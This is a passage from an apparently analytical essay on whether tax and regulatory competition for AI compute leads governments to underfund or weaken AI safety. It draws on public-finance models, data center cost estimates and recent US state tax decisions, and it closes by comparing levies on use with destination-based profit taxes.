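At an ε of 1, a higher tax brings in no extra revenue. ε also depends on the tax rate, because a one percent increase in a small tax matters little to a data center's owner. If the tax were $4,000 per megawatt instead of $100,000, and each extra dollar of tax drove away the same share of compute as before, ε would be 0.01 and the hurdle would be $1.01. So a country that taxes compute lightly can raise a little more from it at almost no extra cost.

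### Where the lost revenue goes

The owners of the 2.5 megawatts in the example move that capacity to other countries and pay tax there. If those countries charge the same rate, their treasuries together gain the $250,000 that the first country lost. This is the fiscal externality, in which one government's tax drives part of its tax base to other countries. The government leaves their gain out of its calculation because its own residents get none of it.

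If every country raises its charge by $1,000 at the same time, moving no longer saves the owners anything, so all the compute stays where it is. The return r falls by the full $1,000 per megawatt, which means the owners bear the whole tax. Each country collects an extra $1 million. Residents own the world's compute in equal shares, so those in each country lose $1 million of investment income. Each dollar of revenue again costs residents one dollar, and the hurdle returns to $1.

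Zodrow and Mieszkowski prove that countries acting separately provide less of the public good, and are worse off, than if they used a tax that drove nothing away. The countries all set the same tax rate, so no compute moves. Each government still spends too little because it expects compute to leave if it alone raises the rate. Governments could therefore be under this pressure even when no compute visibly relocates.

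Two of the assumptions make the problem look worse than it probably is. One is that the world's stock of compute is fixed, when companies can in fact order fewer chips if the return falls. Wilson concludes that, for capital in general, this weakens the fiscal externality but doesn't remove it, since only some of the capital that a tax drives away goes to another country. A joint tax rise would still have a cost, because companies would buy fewer chips, so the hurdle would stay somewhat above $1.

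When a large country taxes capital, the return on capital falls everywhere, so owners gain less by moving their capital abroad and less of it leaves. In the models that Wilson surveys, large countries therefore set higher taxes than small ones, and tax rates rise as the number of competitors falls. A country that hosts a lot of foreign-owned capital also has a reason to tax it, because part of the burden falls on owners abroad. Such a country may even spend more than the efficient amount, so the models do not show that every country taxes too little.

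Differences in size also complicate any agreement. Small countries attract capital with their lower taxes, and a small enough country can be better off under tax competition. Such a country would lose by joining a common tax on compute unless the others paid it to join. An agreement on tax rates also leaves governments free to compete in other ways. Wilson describes a model in which two countries that coordinate their tax rates can undo part of the agreement by auditing less. In *Open Economy Public Finance*, Wildasin (2023) counts public spending and regulation among the ways governments compete, and sees no sound economic reason to expect taxes alone to decide where people and businesses go. If governments agreed only on a compute tax, they might compete harder by weakening safety rules.

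### Safety rules that act like a tax

Suppose a country requires data centers to guard model files against theft, keep records of large training runs, and hold back each new system until inspectors have tested it. Each requirement raises the cost of hosting developers there. Owners of compute care about the total of taxes and compliance costs, so compute leaves until F′(K) = r + t + c, where c is the compliance cost per unit of compute. Unlike a tax, these requirements bring the government no revenue.

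Zodrow and Mieszkowski's arithmetic also applies to rules, though they do not discuss them. Suppose a new rule costs $1,000 per megawatt in the example country. As with the tax, 2.5 megawatts leave and residents lose about $1 million in wages and rents. The treasury loses $250,000, and replacing that money through the tax on compute costs residents about $333,000. A rule with $1 million of compliance costs therefore costs the country about $1.33 million. If residents value the protection at $1.2 million, their government will reject the rule. If all countries adopted it together, no compute would move, the cost to each would be $1 million, and residents everywhere would be better off.

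In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab studied local governments that choose a tax on mobile capital and a standard for environmental quality at the same time. These governments want capital because it raises wages. If the residents are alike and decide by majority vote, they set the tax at zero and the standard at the point where a slightly cleaner environment is worth exactly what it costs, so competition for capital does no harm. In the example, without a tax on compute, the government loses no tax revenue when the 2.5 megawatts leave. Residents compare $1 million of lost wages and rents with $1.2 million of protection and adopt the rule.

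The result changes if the government taxes capital for any reason. Residents then lose tax revenue as well as wages when capital leaves, so they accept a lower standard to keep it. For AI, this would mean that a country relying on data centers for revenue writes weaker safety rules than its residents would otherwise want.

A tax on capital does not have to have this effect. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) presents a later version of the model in which governments provide services to firms and charge for them. The best tax then equals the value to firms of the public services they use and the pollution they are allowed to emit. A data center would pay for its roads and for the risk the country lets it create. If it left, the country would lose the payments but would no longer have to provide the roads or bear the risk, so it would have no fiscal reason to weaken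 its rules. That reason arises when a country taxes compute above this level and spends the surplus on something else.

Oates and Schwab's efficient outcome also depends on three conditions that AI may not meet. First, residents have to be alike, or those who earn rent from a data center can outvote those who bear the risk. Second, the country has to be small. *Petchey's (2015) Extension of Oates & Schwab's (1988) Efficiency Result Revisited* (Eichner and Pethig, 2017) shows that the efficiency result fails for a jurisdiction large enough to influence prices, as the United States might be in the market for compute. Third, the harm has to stay local, which is the least plausible of the three conditions for AI.

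### Do governments need the money from compute?

In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's main case, governments have to tax capital because they cannot raise enough money any other way. If they could charge every resident a fixed sum, they would drop the tax on capital and the hurdle would be $1. Real governments rarely charge fixed sums, but they do tax wages and purchases, so they don't have to close a testing laboratory when a data center leaves.

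Safety agencies are also cheap by the standards of government. In a hypothetical country that collects $1 trillion a year in taxes, a testing agency that costs $100 million a year would need one cent of every $100 collected. If such an agency has too little money, it is more likely because the government wants to spend the money on something else, or does not take the risk seriously, than because it lacks tax revenue. Revenue lost to a shrinking tax base would matter much only if the tax base were very small or the agency very large.

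Taxes on wages do not remove the problem entirely. Wilson describes a model he wrote with Sam Bucovetsky in which small countries tax only labor and still provide too little of the public good. A higher tax on wages makes people work less, so firms need less capital. That capital goes abroad and raises wages there, a benefit the first country ignores. But this effect applies to schools and hospitals as much as to AI safety, and it matters little for something that costs a cent in every $100.

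Competition may affect what governments buy more than how much tax they collect. In a 1997 paper that Wilson discusses, Michael Keen and Maurice Marchand argue that governments competing for capital spend too much on things that make capital more productive and too little on things that only residents enjoy. An official with $100 million for AI could spend it on a power line to a new data center or on people who test models for dangerous abilities. The power line brings compute into the country, while the testers may annoy the owners of that compute.

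A government may weaken a safety rule to keep data centers even if it collects little or no tax from them. It only has to think that hosting another unit of compute is worth more to the country than it costs. Wilson points out that t in the formula can stand for any such gap, which for compute could include jobs, prestige and military advantage as well as tax revenue. A subsidy has the opposite effect, because the government saves money when a subsidized data center leaves, but governments that subsidize data centers presumably expect to get back more than they spend.

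Rules can also cost developers far more than a safety agency costs taxpayers. If inspectors delay the release of a new model by two months, the developer may lose much more than the government spends on the inspectors' salaries. The developer can avoid that loss by moving, provided that the rule applies where it trains or runs its models and not wherever it sells them. Lenient regulation is therefore a more plausible result of competition for compute than a shortage of public money, though this is an inference from economic models of capital in general.

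The closest discussion of AI itself suggests the same thing but includes no measurements. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, and that companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the regulators. If countries' rules differ, companies can shop for the easiest ones, but they also have to pay to comply with several sets of rules. Lancieri expects this to produce both pressure for common rules among groups of like-minded countries and strong resistance to them. His examples come from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing.

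### Did American states weaken their pollution rules?

American states compete for factories and have long had some freedom to set their own pollution rules. Oates reasons that a race to the bottom would have worsened air quality until 1970, when the federal government took over the main standards. National emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide grew until then. But emissions of particulates, the main ingredient of smoke, had been falling since the late 1940s, and by 1956 there were about 82 local programs against air pollution. Some states later regulated pesticides more strictly than federal law required.

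In the 1980s the Reagan administration returned some environmental duties to the states, which gave researchers a second test. Two of the studies that Oates reviews found no general decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control, and one of them found spending was higher than expected from earlier trends. A third found that states spent more when their neighbors had strict rules, but did not spend less when their neighbors were lax.

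State officials did worry about losing factories. In a survey by the legal scholar Kirsten Engel, 88 percent of environmental agency officials said that concern over where industry would locate affected their state's decisions. Oates replies that such concern is compatible with efficient standards, since residents ought to count lost wages as a cost. That is fair, but improving air quality doesn't show that standards are efficient either. The theory predicts that standards will be below the efficient level, not that they will fall every year, so a state's air could get cleaner for decades while its standards remained too weak.

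The size of the shortfall matters more than its existence, but Oates cites only one indirect estimate of it. Ian Parry simulated tax competition between regional governments that can tax only mobile capital and found losses typically below 3 percent of revenue. Oates warns against applying this figure directly to regulation.

The record is somewhat reassuring about harms that voters notice. People in Pittsburgh could see the smoke and demand that the city act. The same pressure might work against fake sexual images or chatbots that give children dangerous advice. It seems less likely to work against a small chance of a catastrophe inside a developer's data center, a risk that residents cannot observe and may never have heard of. American states also had a federal government above them that could set minimum standards. Countries competing for compute have no such authority, as Wilson notes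 of sovereign nations in general.

### Competition as a check on waste

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that tax competition is beneficial. In their view, governments grow larger than their citizens would like, and the threat that people and capital will leave limits that growth. Someone who expects governments to write pointless AI rules, or to set up safety agencies that mostly produce paperwork, could say the same about competition for compute. If a government would otherwise do too much, pressure to do less may bring it closer to the efficient amount.

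The models that Wilson surveys support part of this. In one, by Wilson and Roger Gordon, officials like large budgets, but workers can move to wherever they get the best services for their taxes, so officials have to waste less to attract them. Residents end up better off than if workers could not move, even though competition also keeps tax rates too low. Other models, in which governments care partly about their own size and partly about their citizens, give mixed results. Evidence does not settle the matter. Both sides expect government to shrink as more governments compete, so confirming that would not show which side is right, and studies have had trouble confirming even that.

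Brennan and Buchanan's argument is weak for AI safety because competition discourages useful rules as well as wasteful ones. In the 1,000-megawatt example, the threat of departure adds 33 cents to every dollar of compliance costs, whether the rule prevents thefts of dangerous models or only makes companies fill in forms. A government might drop the useful rule first if that rule costs developers more. Mobile workers can push for better services because they live where those services are, but the owner of a data center may live on another continent and may gain nothing from rules that protect the people who live near it.

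The case for competition depends on how strictly governments would regulate AI without it. If they would regulate far too heavily, competition might be worthwhile even if it removed some useful rules along with many useless ones. But if they already do too little, because the harms are rare or hard to see, competition makes the shortfall worse.

### Can a country tax a cluster?

In the early 2000s, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman offered a different reason to doubt the race to the bottom. Firms in the same industry often gain from being close together, because they share suppliers and skilled workers. A firm that leaves the cluster loses those gains, so it will accept a somewhat higher tax to stay. Economists call the extra profit from a good location a rent, and a government can tax part of it without driving firms away.

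Suppose a cluster makes each megawatt of compute worth $30,000 more per year than elsewhere. The country can then charge up to $30,000 more than its competitors before an owner gains by moving. Within that range ε is zero, and a dollar spent on safety needs to yield only $1 in benefits. A country with a strong AI cluster could likewise adopt stricter rules without losing compute or needing other countries to agree.

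But extra taxes and the cost of complying with rules both come out of the same rent. If the country already takes $25,000 in extra tax, it can impose only $5,000 in extra compliance costs before compute starts to leave. The government also has to guess how large the rent is, and guessing too high could drive firms out. Each firm that leaves makes the cluster less valuable to those that remain, so a small outflow can turn into a large one. Officials who know this may keep the total of taxes and compliance costs well below the limit. Countries without a cluster have no such rent to tax and still compete with one another for whatever compute can move.

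A cluster may consist of researchers who want to work near each other, while the chips they use are hundreds of miles away, wherever there is land and electricity. In that case the rent comes from the researchers' location, so a tax on data centers would capture little of it.

In *Tax Competition and the Nature of Capital*, Baldwin and Forslid observe that the standard model of tax competition depends on investors who do not care what the host country offers its residents. That is reasonable for machines, whose owners can live anywhere. But skills move with the people who have them, and those people care about local schools, streets and hospitals. Baldwin and Forslid find that when similar countries compete for this kind of capital, the result may be the socially optimal tax rate. A government that competes for AI researchers therefore has some reason to provide what residents want, including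 protection from AI accidents if researchers value it. Competing for data centers gives it less reason to do so, because their owners may live elsewhere.

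## How easily AI training and data centers move

A developer can keep its researchers in San Francisco, train a model in Texas and assign the profits to a subsidiary in another country. How easily AI moves depends on whether the thing moving is a single training run, a new data center, the legal home of profits and intellectual property, or the company with its staff. The model in which governments lose compute when they tax it applies to each of these only if a higher tax or a stricter rule would cause it to move.

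### Training runs

Moving a training run means copying its data and code to another set of chips, which do not have to be near customers. A developer with large clusters in two countries can train models in either without building anything.

The main limit on moving AI training is that few places have enough chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent in China, where American export controls restrict access to the best chips. Europe's major publicly known AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon and Anthropic use at New Carlisle, Indiana. A developer that wanted to move a very large training run out of the United States would have few places to go, and the chips there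 would probably already be in use.

A tax or rule that applies only to training would be easier to avoid than one that applies to all compute. Suppose a developer has two equal clusters in different countries, and each spends half its time on training and half on serving customers. If one country taxes training, the developer can do all its training in the other and serve customers from the first. Both clusters stay full, and the tax raises nothing. Rearranging the work this way would not avoid a tax on all compute. The example is hypothetical and assumes that the work can move freely between the clusters.

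### New data centers

A company can choose among sites before it builds a data center. The finished building cannot move, but most of its contents wear out quickly. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial cost. According to Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, AI operators often replace them after about three years. If a government raises taxes on an existing data center, the building will stay, but the operator may install its next generation of chips elsewhere.

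To find out what drives that choice, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. They counted construction, chips, electricity, taxes, the time needed to start operating and 12 years of revenue. In the United States such a data center is worth roughly $10 billion, and various changes would reduce that value as follows:

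| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Loss of the immediate federal tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

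Delay costs the most because a data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. The time from project approval to running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the grid is the biggest problem for most operators, and some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium because of the German backlog.

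Taxes can decide between two sites that are about equally fast. The UAE ranks first, ahead of the second-placed United States by 3.5 percent of a data center's value, and losing state tax breaks would cost an American data center almost as much, 3.4 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that taxes are secondary, which is right for a choice between a fast country and a slow one. Typical American state tax breaks are worth about seven months of delay, so they could not make up for the 18-month gap between Germany and the United States.

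Sites in neighboring American states may differ even less. Walczak, of the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, thinks many operators may rule out states that tax their equipment. Capital in general responds much less sharply to taxes. Walczak cites an estimate that if states cut their taxes on business purchases by a quarter, and made up the revenue from other sales, their stock of capital would grow by 1.2 percent.

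A country where data centers can open quickly can also charge for that speed. If a data center can open a year sooner there than anywhere else, its owner should be willing to pay up to about $550 million more, whether in tax or in the cost of complying with safety rules. This is a rent like the one Baldwin and Krugman described for clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a similar bargain, in which governments offer fast approval, but not subsidies, to projects that meet conditions such as tax commitments. But the amount a country can charge is limited. A year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and so would a tax that cost as much as the delay.

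Security can also change the ranking. The UAE ranks first when the war between the United States and Iran is left out. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's data center in the UAE, and in a scenario with a long war, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

These estimates are tentative, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say. Companies keep much of the relevant data private, each country's timeline is a rough median, and training the most advanced models now takes more than 100 megawatts. The estimates also show what a change costs a company but not how many companies would leave because of it, so they do not provide a value for ε, the response of the tax base in the earlier model.

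### What governments offer

In February 2026 India announced a 20-year tax holiday for global data centers, covering services that companies sell abroad. Tax authorities normally check the prices that one part of a company charges another, because a low price moves profit out of the country. Under the "safe harbor" that comes with the tax holiday, Indian authorities accept a price 15 percent above cost. If a subsidiary spends $100 million running a data center for its American parent, it can charge $115 million and report a profit of $15 million, however much the parent earns from the models that run there.

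In the Bloomberg Government column *India Data Center Safe Harbor Shows US States Must Stop Handouts* (2026), the tax law professor Andrew Leahey writes that this certainty may matter more than the holiday, and predicts that data centers will eventually leave American states for India. Slow construction in India makes that unlikely to happen soon. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth place to second in the Carnegie ranking.

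American states compete mainly by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. At the average rate, Walczak calculates, that tax would cost a $1 billion data center $58.3 million in its first year and $9.7 million in each later year. The exemptions have cost states far more than they expected, according to Bloomberg Government and, for Ohio, Fortune (2026):

| State | Forecast or early annual cost | Later annual cost |
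|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| Ohio | $136 million | Nearly $1.6 billion |
| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion |
| Georgia | $10 million | $625 million |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million |

Even these totals are uncertain. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies and wants to end these exemptions, found that 14 states do not disclose their losses, as News From The States reports. The group counts Georgia among the states that lose at least $1 billion a year. Local governments also offer subsidies. For the New Carlisle site, the group estimates subsidies of $8.2 billion over several decades, according to Fortune (2026).

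Large subsidies do not prove that compute is mobile, because a company collects a tax exemption whether or not it would have come anyway. Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission. Besides the state's tax exemption, the region had a strong fiber network, cheap and reliable power, available land and big customers nearby. Data center representatives unanimously told the commission that losing the exemption would hurt the state, but they benefit from it. The commission estimated that each dollar of lost revenue brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue, so the exemption has been a net cost to the treasury.

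Secrecy may raise the offers. Brookings describes negotiations in which companies play states and towns against one another, and officials hurry because they fear missing out. An official who does not know what the rival site has offered, or whether there is one, can easily offer more than the company needed to build there.

### States that pulled back

In 2026 several states began to limit these offers. Virginia's senate voted to end the sales tax exemption, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that this would "effectively halt investment", as Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026) reports. As a compromise, the legislature kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028.

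A data center that runs at full power all year pays about $96,000 per megawatt under this tax, close to the hypothetical $100,000 charge in the earlier example. For a 100-megawatt data center, that is $9.6 million a year. If the tax lasted 12 years instead of two, the total would be about $116 million, still less than the cost of a three-month delay.

Virginia also refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year. The National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget, not to discourage building. The refund also matters for tax competition, because once collections pass the cap, the state still gets its $600 million if one data center leaves. The tax therefore gives the state no reason to weaken a safety rule to keep that data center.

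Other states went further on exemptions:

- Ohio stopped granting new ones in May. Governor Mike DeWine said the pause would last until he leaves office, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). Business groups and labor unions warned that investment would go to other states.
- Arizona will accept no applications from July 2026 through June 2029, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.
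- Utah kept its sales tax exemption but will restrict local incentives for large data centers to special zones from May 2027. A comparison by the Utah Legislature shows that neighboring Nevada still offers to waive up to 75 percent of property tax, while Colorado and New Mexico offer nothing.
- Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers and kept it for new data centers, as Plautz (2026), in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*, reports. This is what the theory of tax competition would predict, since an operator with a building and a grid connection is less likely to leave than one still choosing a site.

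Texas has delayed data centers rather than taxing them. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers that want to connect to the state's power grid, and the grid operator immediately stopped letting those of 75 megawatts or more switch on. In September Abbott halted their permits too, and announced that the next legislature would work to "eliminate any financial incentives for data centers", according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Permits resumed in mid-November, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. For a 100-megawatt project that was otherwise ready, a three-month wait would cost more than half of what typical state tax breaks are worth.

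The Texas queue also shows how hard it is to estimate how much investment a state could lose. In August it held more than 1,800 projects, mostly data centers, with a potential demand of 474 gigawatts, while the state's record peak is a little over 90. The grid operator excluded 302 gigawatts of requests from its first study, and the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the demand would never come. An official who counted every project in the queue would greatly overestimate the investment that a tax or safety rule could drive away.

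Lawmakers in these states were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and budgets, not dangerous AI, but they were willing to risk losing data centers over costs that voters could see. Comparing later construction in Ohio and Arizona with construction in states that kept their exemptions would give better evidence of how easily data centers move than the industry's warnings do. The comparison may understate that mobility, because several states pulled back at once and left companies with fewer places to go.

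### Profits and intellectual property

A developer can move profits without building anything, by assigning the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks' Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026), by a director of a company that supplies the industry, points out that a company may build in one country, route its profits through another and shift its computing work between them. India's safe harbor allows this separation because it requires a fixed markup on the cost of the data center and leaves the rest of the profit to the parent.

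Tax authorities can challenge artificial prices that subsidiaries charge each other, and an international minimum tax on large multinationals reduces the gain from using a tax haven. Most American states limit profit shifting within the country more simply, by dividing up a company's profit mainly or entirely according to where its sales are. Moving a data center or a patent to another state therefore has little effect on how the profit is divided. States that also count property claim a larger share of the profit when a company builds there, which Walczak considers a reason to build elsewhere.

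When an AI company shifts its profits abroad, the chips, the staff and the danger stay where they were. The government loses tax revenue it could have spent on safety, but it can still inspect the data center.

### The company and its staff

People are harder to move than profits. Walczak observes that many companies have kept their headquarters in California but put their data centers in other states, to a far greater extent than a wish to spread out their sites would explain. Among states with large concentrations of data centers, only California broadly charges them sales tax.

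*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, uses patent records since 1977 to measure how inventors respond to income tax. It focuses on "superstars", the inventors with the most influential patents. When the share of income that top earners keep after tax rises by one percent, the number of foreign superstars in a country rises by about one percent, but the number of domestic superstars rises by only about 0.03 percent.

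Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign and 1,000 domestic superstars and cuts its top tax rate from 50 to 45 percent. Top earners would keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 10 percent more. The country would gain about 100 foreign superstars and three domestic ones.

AI laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world, so the higher figure is relevant to them. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes. But inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did more of its research there, which is the case for a laboratory with most of its researchers in one city. The estimates are for taxes on inventors' own income. A tax on data centers does not directly reduce researchers' take-home pay, so it gives them much less reason to leave.

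### Have safety rules driven developers away?

The claim that developers will leave a country that regulates them is easy to confuse with the claim that they will stay but fall behind foreign rivals, which would shift development abroad without anyone moving. Vice President JD Vance made a version of the second claim in Paris in 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI and Google have also presented AI policy as part of a global race.

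Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even on its own terms. A country that drops its safeguards gains at most a short lead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty about future legal requirements. And deregulation makes a country less secure if it makes it easier for enemies to get tools for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

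The point about short leads is the strongest of these, but short leads also limit what one country's safety rules can achieve. If a foreign rival can match a dangerous capability within months, regulation at home protects against it only briefly. Abiri's evidence that rules are good for business is weaker. Abiri says investment flows toward regulated markets, but this may be because rich countries both regulate more and attract more investment. Companies' reports that good rules help them are no more reliable than their complaints about bad ones.

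As Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness, and some evidence that rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology. These findings may not apply to AI training, because a developer with clusters in several countries could respond to rules more quickly than a steel mill owner.

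Threats to leave are easier to find than good tests of whether developers would carry them out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up European customers, which is different from moving research or compute to escape a rule. Moving a data center does not exempt a developer from a rule that applies to anyone who sells in a market.

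Showing that rules in California, New York, Illinois or the EU drove a developer away would require evidence of training or staff that moved after the rule and because of it. A new data center in Texas would not be enough, since companies were already moving away from California's servers and sales tax for other reasons. Lancieri's point about conflicting rules also applies, because a developer that moves may have to comply with a second set of rules while the first still covers its sales. No one has proven either that safety rules drive developers abroad or that they never will.

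### Where the tax-competition model fits

The model fits new data centers best, especially when companies choose among American states or among the few countries that build quickly. Even then, delay matters more than tax. A government that charged a moderate safety fee and approved projects promptly could attract more compute than one that charged nothing but took a year longer. Safety rules are most likely to drive data centers away when they delay construction or grid connections.

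Training runs could move faster than data centers in response to a tax or rule aimed only at training, but only to places that already have large clusters. Profits are probably the most mobile, so tax competition seriously threatens revenue from a profits tax, but it is a much smaller threat to data center inspections. The tax competition model is least convincing for whole companies and their established staff, despite evidence that foreign talent responds to taxes.

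## Taxing use or residence instead of mobile capital

A government that taxes compute risks losing it to other countries. Taxing something that stays put, such as residents' purchases, avoids that risk and makes safety cheaper to fund. In the compute example, each dollar of safety spending had to yield $1.33 because 0.25 percent of the tax base left for each one percent rise in the tax (ε = 0.25). If none of the base leaves, ε is zero and each dollar has to yield only a dollar.

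### What an immobile base changes

People who stay in the country can still use less AI. When a levy raises the price of a subscription, some subscribers cancel, so ε is above zero, though it is small at low rates. If developers pass the whole levy on to customers, and a 1 percent higher price cuts use by 1 percent, a 10 percent levy has an ε of about 0.09, and each dollar of revenue costs users $1.10. With a 2 percent levy, it costs them $1.02.

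These extra cents are a different kind of cost from the 33 cents in the compute example. When compute moves abroad, another country's treasury collects tax on it, and the government that lost the compute ignores that gain. No other treasury gains when a student in Greece cancels a chatbot subscription, and the student would lose just as much if every country had the same levy. A government acting alone therefore faces the same cost as governments acting together, so tax competition does not lead it to spend less than they would jointly choose. In this sense, an immobile base removes the fiscal externality in the model, but nobody has tested this on AI.

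Replacing a compute tax with a levy on use would also remove the fiscal reason to weaken safety rules, because the treasury would no longer lose money when a strict rule drove a data center away. Adding the levy on top of the compute tax would not remove that reason. Neither version helps if the government wants data centers for jobs, prestige or military strength. This limit is serious because competition for compute seems more likely to produce lenient rules than empty safety budgets.

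### Conditions for an immobile base

A levy on use has to meet four conditions, or it turns back into a tax on mobile business:

- **Users do not move.** Few people will emigrate to save 5 percent on a subscription.
- **Imports bear the same levy as domestic services.** If Greece taxes only chatbots that run in Greece, customers will switch to chatbots that run in Bulgaria, and the data centers will follow.
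- **Exports are exempt.** If a data center in Greece owes the Greek levy on what it sells to Italians, its operator can avoid the levy by serving them from somewhere else.
- **Businesses get relief for the AI they use in production.** A Greek company that uses AI to write software for foreign customers would otherwise pay a levy that its foreign competitors don't, and it could avoid the levy by moving its programmers.

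Value-added tax (VAT), the main consumption tax in most countries, works this way. It applies to imports, exporters get their tax back, and each business deducts the tax it paid on its purchases.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a proposal by the investor Mark Cuban for a US federal charge on each token, paid by AI providers. The proposal is vague about imports and exports. One critic, Dave Friedman, replied that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones. This is true if the charge applies to tokens that American companies produce. If it instead applies to all tokens that American customers buy, including those from foreign companies, it gives foreign providers no advantage.

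### A data center moves abroad

The country in the earlier example, with 1,000 megawatts of data centers, raises $100 million a year from its tax of $100,000 per megawatt. Its residents spend $2 billion a year on AI services, all supplied by those data centers, so a 5 percent levy on use would also raise $100 million. Then the owner of a 100-megawatt data center moves it abroad and keeps its customers.

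| What happens | Compute tax raises | Levy on use raises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | $100 million | $100 million |
| The 100-megawatt data center moves | $90 million | $100 million |
| All the data centers move | $0 | $100 million |
| The 100-megawatt data center moves, and the levy misses imports | $90 million | $90 million |
| Residents spend 4 percent less on AI, and the data centers sell the spare capacity abroad | $100 million | $96 million |

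The table leaves out the wages and rents that residents lose when data centers leave. Those losses would reduce residents' spending on AI, so the levy would raise slightly less revenue. But the levy gives data centers no tax reason to leave, because their customers pay the same charge wherever the data centers are located.

Some countries would not gain from the change. If the residents of a small country with the same data centers spend only $200 million a year on AI, and foreigners buy the rest, the levy raises $10 million instead of $100 million. Such a country would probably rather keep its compute tax and risk data centers moving abroad.

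### Four taxes that do not depend on where the servers are

Several taxes have this property, but they work differently. In the earlier example, an American investor owns a data center in Norway, and a student in Greece subscribes to a chatbot that runs on it.

| Tax | What it applies to | Who collects it | How taxpayers can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on owners by residence | The investor's profit or wealth | United States | Move away, or hide what they own |
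| Levy on use | The student's payment or tokens | Greece | Use less AI, or seem to live elsewhere |
| Digital services tax | The developer's revenue from users in Greece | Greece | Attribute revenue to users elsewhere |
| Destination-based profit tax | Sales in Greece minus costs in Greece | Greece | Misreport where customers are |

A tax on owners depends on where the investor lives, so moving the data center from Norway to Iceland doesn't avoid it, but the investor can move too. Based on studies of wealth taxes, Wossnig assumes that about 2 percent of households' business wealth moves abroad for each percentage point of tax, and that people also declare less of what stays. The tax also raises money only where AI's owners live, so Greece cannot use it to tax an investor in California.

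Most governments already rely on another residence-based tax, the tax on their residents' wages. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* describes wages as a relatively immobile tax base, unlike income from capital, and warns that AI could shrink that base by replacing workers.

A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from users in a country. Britain has had one since 2020, at 2 percent. Companies can't deduct their costs, so they can owe the tax while losing money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a levy of 3 percent on revenue from the use of AI models. A developer with $10 billion in revenue from its models and $12 billion in costs would owe $300 million under such a levy, and nothing under a profit tax. Digital services taxes also usually don't give business customers relief, so they don't meet the last of the four conditions.

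Alan Auerbach, Michael Devereux, Michael Keen and John Vella set out the destination-based profit tax in *Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation* (2017). A company pays tax on its sales to customers in a country and deducts what it spends there, including the full cost of investment in the year it is made. The tax exempts exports and applies to imports. Say an American developer sells $100 million of subscriptions in Greece and spends $80 million on staff and compute in the United States, and both countries levy the tax at 20 percent. Greece collects $20 million. The United States does not tax the export sales but allows the deduction, so it pays the developer $16 million. Together, the two governments collect a net $4 million, 20 percent of the developer's $20 million profit.

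This design also blocks the usual way of shifting profits. If the developer's American parent overcharges its Greek subsidiary, the subsidiary cannot deduct the payment because it is an import, and the parent owes no tax on it because it is an export, so the price does not affect either company's tax. The drawback, as the $16 million illustrates, is that a country that exports far more AI than it buys could end up paying developers more than it collects from them, which is hard to explain to voters. Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a version in 2016 and dropped it the next year.

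### Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing consumers

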